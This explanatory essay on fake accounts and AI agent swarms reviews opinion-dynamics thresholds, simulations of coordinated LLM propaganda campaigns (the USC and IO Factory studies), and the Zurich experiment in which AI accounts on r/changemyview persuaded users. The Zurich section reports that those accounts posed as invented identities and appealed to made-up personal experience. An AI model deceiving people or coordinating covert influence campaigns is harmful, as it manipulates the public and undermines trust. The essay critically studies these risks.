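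The criticism is only partly fair to the 2024 study. Verdolotti and colleagues describe the original SimSoM as assigning quality uniformly, but Truong and colleagues fitted their quality distribution to tweets. Still, the Italian data show how much the choice of data matters. To match them, Verdolotti and colleagues had 18% of their simulated users post mostly low-quality content, whereas the 2024 model is built so that nearly all such content comes from fake accounts. Activity also varied widely among the Italian users. Half of them posted or reshared no more than once in about 306 days, while the most active tenth did so at least 14 times.

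Verdolotti and colleagues did not rerun the comparison of tactics in a community where real people produce plenty of low-quality content and a small minority do most of the posting. Their study therefore doesn't show whether infiltration would still outperform the other tactics there.

### Why lower quality is not the same as changed opinions

Even a perfectly calibrated SimSoM would not show whether fake accounts can change what people think, because its messages have no topic. Suppose 500 fake accounts all claim that a vaccine causes infertility, and another 500 post a mix of miracle diets, fake concert tickets and celebrity death hoaxes. If the messages are equally appealing, the two groups will have the same effect on relative quality in the model, even though only the first could make a false belief look widespread.

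The measure would also miss a campaign that used accurate information. A swarm could share only true news reports, chosen to make one candidate look corrupt. Since those reports would have high quality, relative quality would stay close to 1 or rise slightly, whatever happened to the candidate's support.

In SimSoM, infiltration means only that real users follow fake accounts. The word is confusing because it also suggests an impostor who joins a group, makes friends and slowly wins its trust. Menczer's 2024 article described fake accounts that gain followers through "believable interactions" with people in the target community, but the model doesn't include those interactions. A user might follow a fake account because it impersonates the local newspaper or because it has given good advice for six months, and both cases are the same in SimSoM. The simulation understates what a patient impostor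 could do if people are more likely to reshare posts from accounts they trust, but it overstates the harm if many followers come from automatic follow-backs by people who never read the posts.

AI matters to the argument only as a reason to expect fake accounts to become more effective. Menczer wrote in 2024 that generative AI makes it much easier and cheaper to create and manage believable accounts. In the model's terms, the same budget would then probably buy a higher γ or φ, but the simulation does not show how much higher.

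Menczer also wrote in that article that it was unclear whether online influence campaigns can sway elections. He and his co-authors leave to future research the question of whether well-placed fake accounts could push users towards a particular outcome, for example by distorting how popular an opinion seems. They compare such accounts to "zealots", the stubborn minorities in a separate family of models where simulated people do hold opinions and can change them.

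## How a small committed group can change a larger one

Physicists and sociologists have studied stubborn minorities for decades, usually with activists in mind rather than fake accounts. In their models, a committed minority is a small group whose members try to convert everyone else and never change their own position. This also describes social bots, which will repeat the same view for as long as their operator wants. Researchers mostly want to know how large such a group must be before the majority adopts its view, and their answers range from a few percent of a community to almost half.

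### A model in which 10% is enough

The best-known figure comes from a simulation in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). It uses the binary agreement model, in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B, or both (AB). At each step, the program picks a random speaker and a random listener. The speaker voices an opinion, choosing at random if they hold both. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it. If they already hold it, both people keep only that opinion.

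Someone who holds B therefore has to hear A twice to switch to A. The first time, they move to AB, and the second time, they drop B. If they hear B in between, they go back to holding only B.

At the beginning, everyone holds B except for a fraction p of the population, who are committed to A. These people speak and listen like everyone else, but nothing they hear changes their opinion. For a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone, Xie and colleagues described the average course of events with two equations:

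dn_A/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_A + 1.5·p·n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

n_A, n_B and n_AB are the shares of the population made up of uncommitted people who hold only A, only B or both. One unit of time contains as many conversations as there are people. Physicists call these mean-field equations because they replace individual encounters with averages. The last term in each equation is the effect of the committed group. People who hold only B start to hold both opinions when a committed member speaks to them, which reduces n_B at a rate of p·n_B. People who hold both switch to holding only A every time a committed member speaks to them, and half the time when they speak to a committed member, which gives the factor of 1.5.

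Suppose the population is a town of 1,000 people and 50 of them (5%) are committed to A. The equations show the town settling at about 886 people who hold only B, 55 who hold both opinions, and just 9 converts who hold only A. In every 1,000 conversations, about 76 people go from holding only B to holding both. Of these, 44 have heard A from a committed member, 8 from a convert and 24 from someone who holds both. But about 76 people who hold both also return to only B in the same period, because nearly everyone they talk to still holds B, so the campaign makes no further progress however long it continues.

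With 100 committed people (10%), the equations have no such balance point. The number of people who hold only B falls, almost stalls at around 650, and then drops to zero as doubters increasingly meet converts and each other. All 900 uncommitted people end up with A.

The exact threshold is 9.79%. Just below it, about 65% of the population still hold only B in the long run, and just above it nobody does. A minority below the threshold can still win with outside help. In the town with 50 committed people, the equations have a second, unstable balance point, where about 454 people hold only B and 276 hold only A. If a scandal pushed the town past that point towards A, the committed minority would convert everyone else.

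In a finite population, random fluctuations will eventually have the same effect, even without a scandal. But Xie and colleagues found that below the threshold, the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large town the change would in practice never happen. Above the threshold, the waiting time grows only logarithmically. They saw similar behaviour in networks where people had about ten contacts each, including networks with hubs.

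### An experiment in which groups tipped at about 25%

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on real people. One of the four researchers, Andrea Baronchelli, later co-wrote the *Science* article on AI swarms. The team recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members played in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of the same face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each player then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to a new partner. The players didn't know how big their group was or what the other pairs were doing.

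Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, planted participants who kept using a different name. In each of the five trials, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other.

All five groups with minorities of 21% or less kept their old name, and all five with minorities of 25% or more switched. In one trial, a single extra confederate made the difference. In the groups that did not switch, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players were using it, and with a minority of 31%, all of them were.

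Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a simple model. In it, each player remembers what their last few partners typed and chooses the name most likely to earn money. With a memory of about 12 rounds, the model correctly predicted 80% of the players' choices.

A player with a memory of 12 rounds switches after meeting the new name in at least 7 of them. When only the confederates use the new name, this happens by chance about once in 1,500 times if they are 15% of the group, and about once in 70 times if they are 25%. Each player who switches makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to switch.

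In large populations, the model's threshold is 24.3%. It is lower if people remember fewer than five encounters, and stays well below 50% even if they remember more than a hundred. The threshold hardly depends on population size, so the number of committed people needed grows in proportion to the community.

Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers tried no minority between 21% and 25%. They also stress that 25% is not universal, since the model gives other thresholds for other settings. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a fairly small group can overturn a convention that everyone else has a financial reason to keep.

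### Bots that silence one side

An operator may not need to change anyone's mind if opponents stop speaking. People who feel outnumbered keep quiet because they fear being isolated. Their side then looks even smaller, and more of them fall silent. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, built an agent-based model of this process and added bots. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, used the same behavioural rules without bots. Each of 1,000 simulated people is for or against something, with an even chance of either, and never changes sides. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor (a random number between 0 and 1) and a confidence level that changes over time. People speak when their confidence exceeds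 their willingness to self-censor.

Confidence depends on what a person's neighbours in the network say. If s neighbours openly agree with the person and o openly disagree, the opinion climate around them is

δ = (s − o) / (s + o)

At each step, the program adds δ to a running total that can't fall below zero and converts the total into a confidence score. The program doesn't count silent neighbours, so each person who goes quiet changes the mix of opinions that everyone around them sees.

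Under this rule, a single bot can have a large effect. Suppose a woman has five neighbours who openly agree with her and five who openly disagree. Her δ is 0, and if nothing changes she keeps speaking for ever. If one bot joins the other side, δ becomes (5 − 6)/11, or about −0.09. This small disadvantage is added to her running total at every step. If the total started at 0.8, it reaches zero after nine steps, and she will have fallen silent by then. Her friends then have one fewer ally and may fall silent too.

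Ross and colleagues found that bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough for their side to dominate the public debate in two out of three cases. Without bots, each side had a 50% chance of winning, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019), so the bots changed the winner in roughly one debate in six.

The result also depends on where the bots are in the network and how densely it is connected. The most central actor determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time, so a few bots at the center should achieve much more than the same number at the edge, where new bots start because they have no followers.

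Cabrera and colleagues also found that the even split mattered. When they moved away from 50:50, the smaller side found it much harder to keep speaking, and below about 30% of the population it fell almost completely silent. A few bots would probably not rescue a position that most people reject, though Cabrera and colleagues did not test this.

Separate communities protected minority views. In a network of ten communities with no links between them, about 20% of people still openly expressed the less popular view at the end. With many links between the communities, the figure fell to 1.5%, because the side winning overall could also silence its opponents in places where they had been strong.

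### Why silence is not the same as agreement

The model measures the climate of opinion, meaning what people are willing to say in public. Each simulated person's private opinion is fixed from the start, and Cabrera and colleagues write that the model is not meant for studying how people change their opinions. The Star nevertheless reported that bots can shape "public opinion", which most readers would take to include what people privately think.

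*Private-Public Opinion Discrepancy* simulates a society in which publicly expressed opinion sometimes swung strongly from one side to the other while private attitudes remained much more stable. In the model in *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers by Learning from the Feedback*, a minority whose members mostly talk to each other can dominate public debate while the majority stays silent. A secret ballot could then produce a very different result from the one social media suggests. But the majority's silence can still have consequences, for example if politicians read the comments and drop a popular policy.

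*The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an article in Germany's Tagesspiegel Background, called the bot model "methodologically bizarre" and treated it as part of an exaggerated panic about bots. The criticism is partly justified, because nobody had compared the model's overall results with a real debate. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own version. They based the rules for individual behaviour on earlier research, but had no suitable data to test what happens when a thousand people follow those rules together.

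Other models do let bots change beliefs. Keijzer and Mäs, in *The strength of weak bots*, tried to explain why bots' posts seem to spread quickly even though bots have little contact with human users. In their simulation, bots with few human contacts could still spread falsehoods, so a low follower count doesn't prove that a bot is harmless.

### Why the thresholds differ

| Study | What counts as a change | Who meets whom | What people have at stake | Minority needed |
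|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Everyone adopts the minority's opinion | Anyone, at random | Nothing | 9.8% |
| Centola and colleagues | More than half of the other players use the new name | Anyone in a group of 20 to 30, at random | Money for matching a partner | 21–25% |
| Ross and colleagues | One side dominates what people say in public | Neighbours in a network with hubs | Fear of isolation | 2–4%, for a 66% chance |

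The figure in the bot model is low in large part because the bots start with half of the population on their side and only have to break a tie. The committed minorities in the other two studies start with everyone against them.

The gap between 10% and 25% probably has more to do with how much exposure it takes to change one person. In the binary agreement model, two conversations in a row are enough. A player who remembers 12 rounds of the naming game needs to see the new name in most of them before switching. This fits Centola and colleagues' finding that the threshold is lower when memories are shorter.

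Other modelling choices also change the threshold. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), it is also around 10% in some very different models, but it can be anywhere from 10% to 40% if people vary in how committed they are. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the committed group needed ranges from a small minority to almost 50% of the population, depending on the model's settings.

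Sometimes there is no clear threshold. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) describes a simulation of 400 people in which the researchers measured how long a consensus lasted. Minorities of 1% and 5% both made the consensus last longer, and the researchers could not confirm that 10% was special.

These percentages don't convert directly into a number of fake accounts. In the naming experiment, Centola and colleagues let every member of a group meet every other member, so a quarter of the group was also about a quarter of the people each player met. On social media, people hear from only a tiny part of the population, and the effect depends on the share of fake accounts within that part. A Facebook group in which 40 residents argue about a wind farm would need only 14 fake members to pass 25%. If ten million people debated a national issue and met at random, passing 25%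 would take more than three million fake accounts. Small communities therefore look like much easier targets, unless an operator can surround selected people in a large population with fake accounts.

At SimSoM's highest level of infiltration, 22% of the accounts that the average user follows are fake. That is more than twice the threshold in the binary agreement model and close to the one in the naming experiment, though SimSoM's users have no opinions to change. The thresholds apply when committed people speak no more often than anyone else. A bot can post all day, so fewer accounts might be needed. But none of the three studies in the table lets people grow suspicious of someone who keeps repeating the same thing.

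### A name for a face and a view on immigration

These findings may not apply to politics. Players in the naming game didn't care what they called the face as long as their partner called it the same thing, so once enough people used the new name, they benefited from switching. Voters aren't paid to agree with strangers about immigration, and changing sides might lose them friends or go against their sense of who they are. Xie and colleagues similarly say that their model suits situations in which people have little to lose by changing their opinion.

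Centola and colleagues accept that emotional commitment can make people resist change, but in their simulations a slightly larger committed minority could still win when players were biased towards the established name. They also cite studies of women in corporate leadership, which suggested that norms start to shift when a minority reaches about 30%. However, a mild bias towards a familiar name is much weaker than a political identity, and the leadership studies were observational, so they can't establish a threshold.

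Xie and colleagues note that the American civil-rights movement began soon after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This parallel is weak evidence because the figure counts all African Americans, not only committed activists.

Parts of politics are conventions. People look to others to learn which words are polite, which jokes are acceptable, and which opinions they can mention at work without trouble. They have a reason to match their neighbours even if they privately disagree. Centola and colleagues suggest that their results might apply to standards of civility on Facebook and to bullying in teenagers' chat groups. They also mention Chinese government efforts to shift the tone of online discussion by infiltrating social media communities. On this view, a swarm could change what people feel free to say about immigrants long before it changed how anyone votes.

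Political arguments also tend to have stubborn people on both sides, while the minorities in the binary agreement model and the naming experiment faced no committed opponents. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Opinion dynamics*, which shares a co-author, David Garcia, with the *Science* article. They describe work on the voter model, in which people copy a random neighbour. If each side in this model has the same number of people who never change their opinion, even a small number of them can prevent a lasting majority. A swarm that promotes one side of an old political dispute might therefore fail to produce a lasting majority where the simpler models predict a large one.

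Researchers disagree about how the share of a person's contacts who hold an opinion affects whether that person adopts it. Many models assume that people adopt an opinion at a rate proportional to y^α, where y is that share. If α is 2, people mostly follow majorities, and when a quarter of someone's contacts hold a view, y^α is 0.25², or about 0.06. If α is 0.5, y^α is 0.5, which makes the adoption rate eight times as high.

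Starnini and colleagues report that experiments have supported values of α both above and below 1. Experiments that suggest a low α typically involve people without strong prior opinions, while those that suggest a high α tend to test people who already have a view. The second situation is closer to a political argument and less favourable to a small minority. Even a low α doesn't guarantee that a committed group will win everyone over. In one recent model with α below 1, no number of committed people on one side could produce a consensus, probably because the last holdouts also had an outsized influence.

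Laboratory studies also suggest that people are harder to sway than the simplest models assume. In one experiment that Starnini and colleagues describe, participants could revise their answers after seeing other people's, but most often they kept their own. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence. One real person who openly disagrees may therefore spoil a swarm's attempt to fake unanimous agreement.

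Starnini and colleagues conclude that opinion models represent society only if researchers keep testing them against data. Researchers now have much more data than when Xie and colleagues published their threshold, but they have not agreed on one rule for how people change their minds. Some have started to replace fixed rules with language models, which can read an argument and write a reply.

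## Simulations in which the accounts are AI agents

Several recent simulations use language models to play both the fake accounts and the members of the public. Their findings about how AI agents work together are easier to trust than their findings about how the public responds. A real operator might run fake accounts with the same kind of software, but a language model playing a member of the public may react quite differently from a person.

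### Ten operators and forty ordinary users

On 11 March 2026 the University of Southern California (USC) publicised a study of automated propaganda, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, in a press release titled *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). In it, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says that the threat is "already technically possible".

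Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, ran all 50 accounts on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In each of 50 rounds, each agent saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others. It could post, comment, reshare, follow someone or do nothing.

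The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they knew their teammates and planned together. Every five rounds, they saw how their posts had performed and each suggested three ideas, which a separate agent merged into a shared plan.

To measure coordination, the researchers looked for patterns that investigators have found in real campaigns. They counted how often operators reshared and answered each other. To compare what operators wrote, they used software to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how closely the lists matched (1 is a perfect match). They similarly compared the sets of posts that operators reshared.

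| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% | – |
| Density of links among operators (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in posts reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

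The main finding was that telling agents who their teammates were produced coordination nearly as strong as joint planning did. This holds for who interacted with whom, but less well for the overlap in what agents reshared, where knowing their teammates produced less than half of the total increase.

In the first column, operators who didn't know their teammates still sent 82% of their reshares to each other. If they had picked accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%, because only 9 of the other 49 accounts were operators. Most of this coordination therefore came from the shared goal, since ten copies of one model that are all promoting the same hashtag will naturally like each other's posts.

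It is also unclear how much the agents in the second version worked out for themselves. The main text states that no agent received explicit guidelines on coordination, but the appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the improvement may come from agents following those instructions.

Ordinary users reshared the average operator post 0.75 times in the first version, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. They commented equally often in all three, and the operators' audience did not become more diverse. Among the sympathetic users, more than 80% adopted the hashtag after seeing ten operator posts that contained it, while opponents took longer. The researchers note that using a hashtag does not necessarily mean endorsing the campaign, and they did not measure anyone's opinion of the candidate. In the release, Luceri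 named "opinion manipulation and belief change" as the worst scenario, but the experiment did not test for it.

The researchers ran each version three times, so small differences between versions mean little, although Ballon reports that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents. Operators could follow people and gain followers, but the researchers did not test infiltration as a separate tactic; they never compared a campaign focused on winning followers with one that wasn't.

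### A whole campaign with a baseline

Three contributors to the *Science* article (Schroeder, Kunst and Cha) helped to build a much larger simulation, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The simulated influence campaign had ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the result, and ran on a simulated platform with 10,000 "civilians". Google's Gemma 4 31B model chose the actions and wrote the posts. In the active runs, a manager agent guided 1,000 operators. Each active run had a baseline run with the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager.

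The researchers completed 13 such pairs for each of two campaigns. The first tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the second tried to reduce trust in public institutions. They scored each civilian's attitudes from 0 to 10 and calculated the campaign's effect as

effect = (change in the active run) − (change in the baseline run)

Trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points relative to the baseline, support for eating insects rose by 0.132, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant. A further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that scale, but the run had no baseline for measuring an effect.

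These numbers look like measurements of persuasion, but the civilians never decide whether a post has persuaded them. After a civilian sees a post, a language model acting as a judge rates it, and a formula then changes the civilian's attitude by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the judge finds the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how easily that civilian's attitudes change. The repetition weight r shrinks when the civilian has seen the post before. The researchers set the update rate λ for each topic, d is the direction the post pushes, and γ is the judge's confidence. With invented values of 0.5 for p, 0.4 for τ, 0.1 for λ, 0.8 for γ, and 1 for u and r, a post attacking public institutions would lower a civilian's trust by 0.016 points.

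Doubling λ would roughly double the effects. Their direction is also nearly guaranteed, because a relevant post moves its readers in the direction it argues, and the active runs add 1,000 accounts that all argue the same way. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They present the simulation as a way to state such assumptions openly and trace each change in attitude to the posts that caused it.

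The comparison also can't separate the effect of adding 1,000 voices from any effect of their coordination, because the baseline has no campaigners. Separating the two would require another set of runs with 1,000 campaigners who act independently.

In one phase, called integration, operators join conversations among civilians, which resembles infiltration. By the end, about half of the civilians had interacted with an operator. But the researchers didn't run the campaign without this phase, so they can't say how much it contributed. Attitudes moved most while operators were publishing their first material or amplifying it. Integration could still be important, since amplification may work only because operators have already found an audience.

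### Six manipulators and a divided network

Some campaigns try to drive people apart, whichever side wins. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, a preprint from June 2026, studied this goal using networks from Twitter and Reddit as well as artificial ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played the users in most runs. Each user had an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness, and a level of activity. At each step, one user wrote a short post, and everyone connected to them read it and reported a new opinion. Polarisation was the variance of these opinions:

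P = average of (opinion − average opinion)²

If everyone agrees, P is 0. If half of the users are at −1 and half at 1, P is 1.

The researchers turned up to six existing users into manipulators by pushing them to the extreme of whichever side they already leaned towards. Over ten runs per setting, even a few manipulators noticeably increased polarisation, and adding more made it rise faster. Manipulators who never changed their minds did far more damage than those who could change, who often drifted back as other users influenced them.

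Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which users became manipulators: picking them at random, choosing those with the most connections, choosing those who linked distant parts of the network, and spreading them across communities. Spreading them across communities increased polarisation most. This isn't directly comparable with the similar-sounding SimSoM result that targeting hubs backfires, because Truong and colleagues varied who followed the fake accounts, whereas the manipulators here kept the connections they already had. Because the network was fixed, this study didn't test infiltration either, and it is closer to a study of hijacked accounts.

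The community strategy also alternated between communities on the two sides of the issue, while the other strategies had no rule to keep the sides balanced. Six popular users who all lean the same way may pull everyone in one direction, which doesn't necessarily increase the variance. This balance could therefore explain part of the result.

The team then tested ways to reduce the polarisation the manipulators had caused. Some simulated moderators always posted neutral messages, while others opposed whatever view was dominant around them. The contrarians generally worked better in highly polarised networks, but could make matters worse when there were no manipulators. The researchers also tried platform-wide changes, such as showing users neutral content, filtering extreme posts and connecting people to strangers. Making everyone more active had a notable effect, because the manipulators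 no longer dominated the conversation. Most of these measures reduced polarisation, but generally not to the level seen without manipulators.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) adapted the naming game that Centola and colleagues had run with people. The agents tried to choose the same letter as a partner, instead of the same name, and played for points instead of money. Each agent usually remembered its last five rounds. The prompts didn't mention a wider group, yet groups of 24 agents settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

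The groups also developed preferences that single agents did not appear to have. When Llama 3.1 agents had no memory and could choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. But all 40 groups of these agents ended up using M. The bias appeared once the agents had some history. An agent that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

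This hidden preference had a large effect on how many committed agents it took to overturn an established letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

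The zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The figure for Claude is close to the 25% in the human experiment, but the results ranged from 0% to 67%, so at least one model was likely to land near it. Language models seem to have no general threshold. The threshold depends on the model and on whether the committed minority is pushing with or against a preference that tests on a single agent may miss.

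### Predicting what a network will share

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked whether tests on one agent could predict the behavior of a thousand. They used mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, and four short political posts about migration, the police and guns. The prompt described a user who tries to maximise engagement and stated how many of the accounts that user followed had supported the post. The agent then decided whether to share the post, and could reconsider if more of those accounts shared it.

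Whether an agent shared a post depended on more than the percentage of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Both cases are 20%, so a percentage threshold measured in one network may not apply in another where people follow more accounts.

Baumann and Starnini therefore measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares a post when m of them have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination. Since an agent gets another chance whenever m rises, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

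F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent would share with probability 0.1 after one contact and 0.3 after two, the chance that it has shared by the second contact is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. With these values, an existing theory of how behavior spreads through networks closely predicted the results of the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly took off.

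In random networks where agents had five contacts on average, between 6% and 21% of agents had to share the post at the start for it to reach at least half of the network. Only the wording of the post differed between these cases.

Simpler predictions that ignored the number of contacts usually overestimated how fragile networks were. In networks with hubs, they implied that a tiny group of initial sharers could set off a huge cascade, but in the simulations it took roughly 4–13% of agents. Anyone who estimates a swarm's danger from an average user could make the same mistake.

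The close match is less surprising given that each agent saw only the post and two numbers, and had no memory. The researchers also used only one model and one prompt. They chose the first sharers at random, so they did not test infiltration. However, they cite a 2026 preprint by Roberto Passaro and colleagues in which far fewer committed agents could overturn a convention if they occupied the hubs. This doesn't contradict SimSoM, where hubs were targeted but not occupied.

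### Whether language models can stand in for the public

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements that a simulation should meet if researchers want to draw conclusions about people from it.

| Requirement | Meaning | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or characters | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to statistics from the researcher | 93% |
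| Memory | Agents retain what happened earlier | 84% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36% |

The percentages exclude simulations whose papers gave too little information. Overall, 91.1% of simulations broke at least one requirement, and only 14 (2.4%) clearly met all six.

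Awareness is a problem because language models' training data includes descriptions of the classic experiments in social science. When the audit team showed six recent models only the instructions, the models identified the purpose of the simulation in 65% of cases, compared with 51% in a smaller pilot with older models. If this is a trend, better models will be more capable in the role of operators in these simulations but less suitable for the role of members of the public.

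The team also repeated five published experiments with the faults removed. In one on the spread of fake news, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents had seemed to follow the crowd when the prompt told them how many others had picked each answer. The effect was much weaker when they had to learn the others' views through conversation.

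Models may therefore agree too readily when a prompt hints that they should, but they can also be too hard to fool. In the corrected fake-news experiment, agents used their general knowledge to reject false scientific claims, and in nearly all of those runs every agent disbelieved the claim within five rounds. A real community may not contain anyone who knows enough to object.

The audit also has weaknesses. Language models judged whether instructions were too leading, and they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 passed 28% of the simulations, and Gemini 3.7 passed 73%. They agreed only moderately with human judges. Even if a model recognises an experiment, it may not behave differently because of it. One of the five patterns, the growth of networks with a few very popular members, still appeared after the corrections, although the team writes that reported effects "often vanish or reverse".

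Researchers who use these simulations can reasonably reply that many of them are not trying to imitate people. Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat language models as stand-ins for human participants. They also repeated their experiment with random strings and differently worded prompts, in case similar games had appeared in the models' training data, and the groups still developed biases. Baumann and Starnini argue that tests on a single AI agent can be more reliable than laboratory studies of people, because a model responds to a given prompt the same way inside and outside the test. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts much of this and exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves.

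The exemption covers the USC finding that AI operators coordinate with little help, but not conclusions about how a human public would react. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues offer a different defence, that older models reduce persuasion to arithmetic and can't represent tone or argument. They also found similar trends with two other language models. But they told each simulated user in the prompt how stubborn it was and asked for its new opinion as a number, so the results depend on how a model interprets "stubbornness". Opinions in their Reddit network often drifted almost entirely to one side. The researchers suggest that the network's structure might be responsible, but a model that changes opinions too easily could produce the same pattern.

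The obvious check would be to show real people the same posts and compare their reactions with those of the simulated users. None of the three teams (the USC team, Olejnik and colleagues, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues) did this.

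## Experiments on whether AI accounts change people's minds

In at least one experiment, real people argued with AI accounts without knowing it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Users there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, they award its author a "delta", and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion.

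The researchers described the results in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later decided not to publish. Its main finding was that the AI accounts earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters.

### How the Reddit accounts worked

The researchers skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three versions of their system. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also saw another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the community's style.

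Each version produced 16 possible replies, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Author of the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
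| AI, trained on the community's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because more than half of the posts had since disappeared from the site. The missing posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was if people tended to delete posts when the replies annoyed them, and less persuasive if they tended to delete opinions they no longer held.

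The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8%. This is less than half the rate in the draft for the two best versions, but well above the human rate. The figures may still be consistent, because the total includes the weakest version and may include comments on posts that the researchers left out.

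The comparison with humans is also less well controlled than the comparison between the three versions, because the researchers randomised which version replied to a post but did not randomly assign posts to human commenters. The 3% is an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made, whereas every AI reply had been picked over 15 others. The draft has a better comparison, with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year and had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic version did better than about 96% of these experts, and the personalised version did better than about 98%.

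### What a delta shows

A delta is public evidence that someone found an argument good enough to reconsider their view. It doesn't show how much the view changed or whether the change lasted, and the researchers did not follow up with anyone. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, in a community that rewards people for making them. Members of a local Facebook group would probably be less receptive to a swarm that joined to argue about a wind farm.

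The results don't show that AI accounts persuade people better by blending in. Guessing personal details about the poster added only about one percentage point, far less than the margin of error. The version trained to sound like the community did about half as well as the generic one, though this may be a fault of the model it used, since the other two versions drew on three different models.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account claimed an invented identity, such as a profession, an ethnic group or a traumatic experience. About 65% appealed to invented personal experience, 75% cited outside sources, and 93% openly disagreed with the poster on something.

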